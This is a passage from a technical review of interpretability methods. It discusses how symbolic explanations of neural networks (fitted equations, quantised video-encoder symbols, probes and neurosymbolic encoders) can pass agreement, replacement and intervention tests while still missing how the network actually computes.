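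An equation with enough parameters could store every pair separately, like a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted some equations without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and tested them on inputs containing those pairs. With three unseen pairs, an equation that identified the leftover letters but put them in random order would be right one time in six. The equations did substantially better than this for all the networks except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one small network that interleaved letters.

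The equation is only partly readable. A person can understand a role such as "object adjective", but the learned vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A mouse program has only a handful of numbers, each used in a calculation that a person can do by hand.

### Numbered symbols from a video encoder

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried to extract symbols from V-JEPA 2 without choosing a vocabulary beforehand. V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder trained to predict the codes of hidden parts of a video. Liu kept the encoder frozen and trained a small quantiser, which turns each of the encoder's vectors into a symbol from 1 to 8 by assigning it to the nearest of eight learned entries.

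The data were 48 short videos of five activities, compared in pairs such as archery and bowling. Liu reports that the distribution of symbols differed between the activities in every pair, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. But symbol 5 was the most common symbol for all five activities. It appeared almost every time for archery and about 90% of the time for bowling, with symbol 4 making up the rest for bowling.

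These p-values overstate the evidence because, as Liu acknowledges, the tests treated the 1,568 vectors from each video as independent, although there were only nine or ten videos per activity. If each video counts once and there are ten per activity, the difference between archery and bowling depends on a single bowling video, and an exact test gives p = 1. The clearest contrast, between marching and archery, depends on three of the ten marching videos and gives p = 0.21.

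Even a reliable difference would not establish what the symbols mean. Symbol 4 has no formula, so an analyst would have to guess its meaning from the videos, as with ordinary clusters.

None of these four methods uses a DSL like that of the mouse programs, whose features were chosen by experts in one field. Patel and Wetzel's formulas come closest, because the researcher selects a small set of mathematical operations. Hayes and colleagues use a general-purpose programming language with tools for analysing grammar. McCoy and colleagues use an equation over fillers and roles, and Liu uses numbered symbols without rules.

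### What agreement on data can miss

The simplest way to test an explanation is to compare its output with the network's on recorded data. This test may not distinguish between quantities that are correlated in that data, such as Wetzel's two products.

Explanations with learned parameters of their own have another weakness. A flexible probe may achieve much of its accuracy by memorising, yet researchers often take high accuracy as evidence that the code contains the predicted property in a usable form.

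Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 2 and "run" always 5. These labels have no linguistic structure, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. A score of 95% on parts of speech is weak evidence about the code if the probe also scores 90% on the random labels, and much stronger evidence if it scores 40% on them.

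The methods above would benefit from similar controls, such as searching for Python programs that fit the attention heads of an untrained model, or shuffling the activity labels among Liu's videos. Liu instead used random noise as input. This test shows that the quantiser has no built-in bias on noise, but it doesn't show how often a random grouping of real videos would produce the same difference. Freezing the encoder doesn't solve this problem either, because a quantiser divides any set of vectors into groups, even if the set has no natural boundaries.

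### What replacement can miss

Replacing part of a network with its explanation tests whether the explanation preserves what the rest of the network depends on. The rest may depend little on that part, as deleting GPT-2's attention heads showed, so a replacement is convincing only if the network performs clearly better with it than with the part removed.

McCoy and colleagues score an equation by how many correct answers it leads to, rather than by how often those answers match the original model's, right or wrong. GPT-OSS solves 76% of the syllogisms, but an equation that led to the same score might fail on different problems, in which case it would not describe how the model reasons about them.

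Another of their results shows that this concern is real. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model computes at the full stop. The network reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% from the equation's approximations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues interpret the equation as a cleaner version of a structure that the model implements imperfectly. That may be right, but the equation still leaves out whatever in the model's vectors causes the extra errors.

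### What intervention can miss

Changing a code and watching the behaviour is the most demanding of these tests, because the explanation has to predict a specific effect. An attention program that happens to match an unimportant head would pass a replacement test, but changing that head's code would have no visible effect.

Successful edits still don't identify a unique explanation. An equation that counts positions from both ends can imitate one that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues point out that their results therefore show only that some structure of this type fits, not which one the network uses. Removing roles from the equation until it stops working would narrow the choice, but they did not try this.

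An edit can also create a code that the network would never produce from real input, so a surprising response may show only how the network handles such codes. With an average of 90.3%, almost a tenth of the edits had some other result, which the equation does not explain.

### Outside the training conditions

All three tests depend on the inputs that researchers choose. For the particle with potential energy x²/2 + x⁴/4, one formula on Patel and Wetzel's list replaced x² + x⁴/2 with exp(x²), which has the same shape near zero. The slopes of the two expressions differ by less than 3% at x = 0.5, so a test that used only inputs near zero would find almost no difference between them. At x = 2, the slope of the exponential is 11 times as large.

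A formula fitted to a network can differ from the intended law because the network itself has not learned that law. Patel and Wetzel found that some networks had learned a polynomial approximation of the correct expression, and they fixed this by training on a wider range of inputs. Before the fix, the approximation described those networks better than the physical law governing the particle did.

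Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this problem in transformers (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They trained the networks on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified their internal vectors by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the original networks closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on inputs that required the networks to generalise, which are the hardest cases to check in advance.

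### Flipping the class in a neurosymbolic encoder

A neurosymbolic encoder automatically passes the agreement test because its program computes the class for every input, including unfamiliar ones. But the decoder is a neural network and may not use the class "close" as information about distance.

The simulated paths from section 3 allow an exact prediction. The example path there received pushes to the right and down and, without jitter, ended at (15.3, 2.0). Suppose the researcher encodes this path and changes only the horizontal class, from right to left. Reversing the push moves the end of the path 2 × 9.6 = 19.2 units to the left, so the decoder should produce a path that ends near (−3.9, 2.0).

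If the path hardly moves, the neural remainder probably contains its own copy of the push, and the decoder uses that copy. A different failure is possible when the two pushes usually match, because the remainder may then store whether they match instead of the vertical push. The original pushes, right and down, don't match, so changing right to left while keeping "not matched" turns the vertical push upwards, and the path ends near (−3.9, 21.2). The program would still be a perfectly accurate threshold on horizontal position, but its class would also control vertical movement.

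The same experiment would work with mice, although the correct answer isn't known. A researcher could decode one remainder with each of the two classes and measure distance and speed in the resulting paths. If distance changes and speed doesn't, the decoder uses the class roughly as its name suggests. If both change, the class also carries information about speed. The two features should be measured separately because the mouse program combines them, so a shift in either one could change a path's class. The agreement with human labels in section 4 doesn't show how the decoder uses the class, because calculating it doesn't involve the decoder.

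Some flips would produce contradictory codes, such as one that combines the class "close" with a remainder that places the mice in opposite corners. It would make sense to start with paths near the program's threshold, where the recordings contain similar movements in both classes, and to report results separately for paths farther from it.
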